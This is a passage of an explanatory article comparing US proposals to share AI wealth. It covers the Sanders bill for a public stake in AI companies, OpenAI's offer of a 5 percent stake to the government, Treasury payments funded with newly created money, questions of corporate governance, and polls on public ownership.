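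Vice President Vance told Steven Bartlett that Trump liked the idea of a government stake in AI companies, and argued against waiting to redistribute AI wealth through taxes. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, understood Vance's version to mean that the government would buy shares. If so, taxpayers would bear the cost or the national debt would grow, whereas under the other plans companies would give the shares away.

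The administration's main precedent for public ownership is its stake in Intel. In August 2025, the government took 10 percent of the chipmaker in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had promised but not yet paid, according to Better Than Random's newsletter article *Wind of change*. The government took no board seats. Because Intel gave up shares for money it was already expecting, the deal is a poor guide to whether profitable companies would donate stock.

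Fortune (2026) reported that the federal government had invested $27 billion in corporate stakes by July 2026. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, called them "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Fortune pointed out that Congress set up a special inspector general and an oversight panel when the government took stakes in banks during the 2008 financial crisis, but that the new holdings have neither.

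In February 2025, Trump ordered his officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute noted that an executive order cannot create one. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, quoted DeHaven as saying "no formal fund exists".

Congress had not acted on the Sanders bill by August. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) listed Sanders as the only sponsor and showed no action since the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call (2026) had judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before a new Congress takes office in January 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto any bill that passed. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described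 an AI wealth fund as an idea that politicians and think tanks were pitching.

### Altman's turn to ownership

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, long said that AI might make some form of basic income necessary, but has since put more emphasis on ownership. Fortune reported in June that he had been privately suggesting government stakes to administration officials since early 2025. In April 2026, he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in AI-driven growth, according to another Fortune article (2026).

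Altman met Sanders in early June at Altman's request. Altman said he could not support a 50 percent stake but wanted to work with Sanders to promote the general idea, Cappelletti and Kim reported. Under the plan Altman had discussed with the White House, OpenAI would donate the shares, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of its shares. The shares would go into a fund modeled on the one that pays Alaska's yearly dividend, and OpenAI hoped other American AI developers would contribute similar stakes. Morin (2026) calculated that 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. A 3 percent annual payout would give each adult about $5 a year. Even if every company covered by the Sanders bill gave up 5 percent,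 the payout would be about $81.

Anthropic has supported a similar idea, "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). People would own assets in these accounts before AI concentrated wealth, much as Vance wanted workers to have bargaining power before anyone divided the income.

The companies may have other reasons to offer small stakes. Zuckerman (2026) suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic might be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Tech Policy Press similarly called a stake of 1, 2 or 5 percent potential "political insurance". If giving up 5 percent prevented a law that took half, OpenAI's owners would keep much more of the company.

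### Who pays and who depends on Congress

| | Treasury payments with new money | Sanders fund | Small voluntary stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Holders of cash and bonds, if prices rise | AI companies' shareholders | AI companies' shareholders, but far less |
| First payments | Possibly weeks after Congress approves them | Probably a year or more after the bill passes | Undecided |
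| If AI profits disappoint | Payments can continue, with inflation if output is weak too | Payments shrink | Payments shrink |
| Control of the companies | Stays with current owners | Public commission holds half the votes | Mostly stays with current owners |
| Votes in Congress | Needed once, or every year if Congress prefers | Needed every year | Depends on the design |

If output grew as fast as Musk expects, the Treasury could send out new money without anyone losing anything. Otherwise, inflation would reduce the purchasing power of people's cash. At the 9.9 percent rate calculated earlier for payments of $1,000 a month, $10,000 in a checking account would lose about $900 of its value in a year. Ordinary savers would bear that loss as well as the rich, whereas the Sanders levy would fall only on people who own AI companies, although they include workers whose pension funds hold the stock.

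Musk would be among the shareholders who lost most. He holds more than 80 percent of the votes in SpaceX. If the company spun off its AI business to its existing shareholders, the levy would halve his financial stake in that business and cut his share of its votes to a little over 40 percent. The public commission would then outvote him. Under his own proposal, he would keep his full stake and all his votes.

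New money could reach people faster than payouts from the Sanders fund. The Treasury began sending the first pandemic checks about two weeks after Trump signed the law. The Sanders levy would take effect 90 days after enactment, which is also the deadline for existing companies to separate their businesses. The Treasury would then have to value any shares that had no market price. The payout would depend on the fund's average value over a full fiscal year, which nobody would know until the year ended.

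Payments from the fund would also depend on politics, and could stop if Congress missed a budget deadline, even with trillions of dollars in the fund. A permanent law like the one behind Social Security could protect either kind of payment from yearly votes. Individual accounts would give recipients more protection because they would own the shares themselves. This would also address more of Vance's objection to making people dependent on the government.

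### What ownership would do to the companies

Some critics of public stakes expect the government to care too much about AI profits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that ownership would give the government a reason to clear away regulations, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of workers and users. Axios noted of OpenAI's offer, for example, that a government with a stake in the company would have an interest in whether to limit the release of its models.

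Others expect the government to care too little about profits. Reason (2026) objects that directors who can act against a company's financial interests would shrink the fund meant to pay the public. If the commission's decisions lowered the companies' value by 20 percent, the $808 payment would fall to about $646.

Rules that limit political control of the companies tend to increase the risk that the government will regulate them leniently to protect its investment, and vice versa. Sanders gives his commission social goals so that it will not pursue only returns, but Reason objects to those goals. A non-voting stake, closer to the Intel model, would keep officials out of the boardroom but leave the government with a financial reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press would combine any public stake with firm rules against immunity from antitrust law, liability or safety regulation.

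Neither approach settles DeHaven's objection that the government also buys from AI companies, taxes them and can prosecute them. The government could use any of these roles to put pressure on a company, whether or not it had a seat on the board. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalization and called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Michael Bloomberg, the former New York mayor, argued in *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea* that both parties were attracted by quick money and ignoring the longer term.

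Analysts also told The Center Square, a news service, that Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. The bill partly addresses this by treating a company that moves its headquarters overseas as American if most of its stock stays with the same owners, or if its managers and a large part of its business remain in the United States. But it could not stop founders from starting their next company in another country.

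Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that the companies built AI from the books, code and conversations of millions of people, so the public is claiming a share of something it helped to make. DeHaven answers that Norway and Alaska filled their funds with income from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas this levy would take shares from private owners. The training data did come from the public, but so far no law gives the public a property right in the companies that used it.

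Supporters of public ownership also value control for its own sake. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of public stakes. A monthly check might replace a worker's wages, but it would give her no say in how companies use AI. Treasury payments would leave those decisions to the current owners, under whatever rules Congress passed.

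### Why the two could work together

AI could make the country richer without making AI companies very profitable. If many companies offer equally good models and robots, competition will force them to cut prices, and most of the gains will go to customers. A public fund would then earn little. But prices are also most likely to fall in this situation, so the Treasury could send out new money with less risk of inflation.

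If a few companies dominate instead, they can keep prices high and collect large profits. The fund would do well, but the deflation Musk expects would be less likely, and paying people with new money would be riskier. The two policies therefore suit different outcomes, and a government that doesn't know which to expect has some reason to prepare for both.

The two approaches also differ in scale and timing. At 3 percent, Sanders's fund would cover about 7 percent of the cost of sending every adult $1,000 a month. Congress could begin with smaller payments funded by taxes and let the fund cover more of the cost as it grew. It could also reserve newly created money for slumps, as Bernanke proposed. This combination would still need a levy on AI companies, or at least large donations of stock, so Musk would still face a cost that his own plan avoids.

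### What Americans told pollsters

In a Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent favored forcing AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund, the central idea of the Sanders bill. Stanciuc (2026), who reported the result in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, cautioned that the wording of such questions can affect the answers.

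A poll for the business channel CNBC found much less support for public ownership in general. Only 19 percent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own a portion of US-based companies, while 49 percent did not and 32 percent were undecided, according to a July summary by Opinion Today. The 50-point gap between the two polls is too large to be explained by sampling error. The other poll asked about AI companies and a public fund, while CNBC's asked about the federal government and companies of every kind. Many people may want to share in AI wealth but distrust the government as a shareholder.

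In a third poll, the most popular option, chosen by 39.9 percent, was taxing AI companies and data centers to fund a dividend for all Americans. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) asked 1,000 adults to check any of seven policy ideas that they wanted state or federal policymakers to adopt. Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing. The 39.9 percent is not comparable with the 69 percent, because someone who leaves a box unchecked may still support the idea when asked about it directly.

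Like Musk's proposal, that dividend would send money to everyone, but the AI companies would pay for it. None of the three polls asked about checks funded with newly created money.
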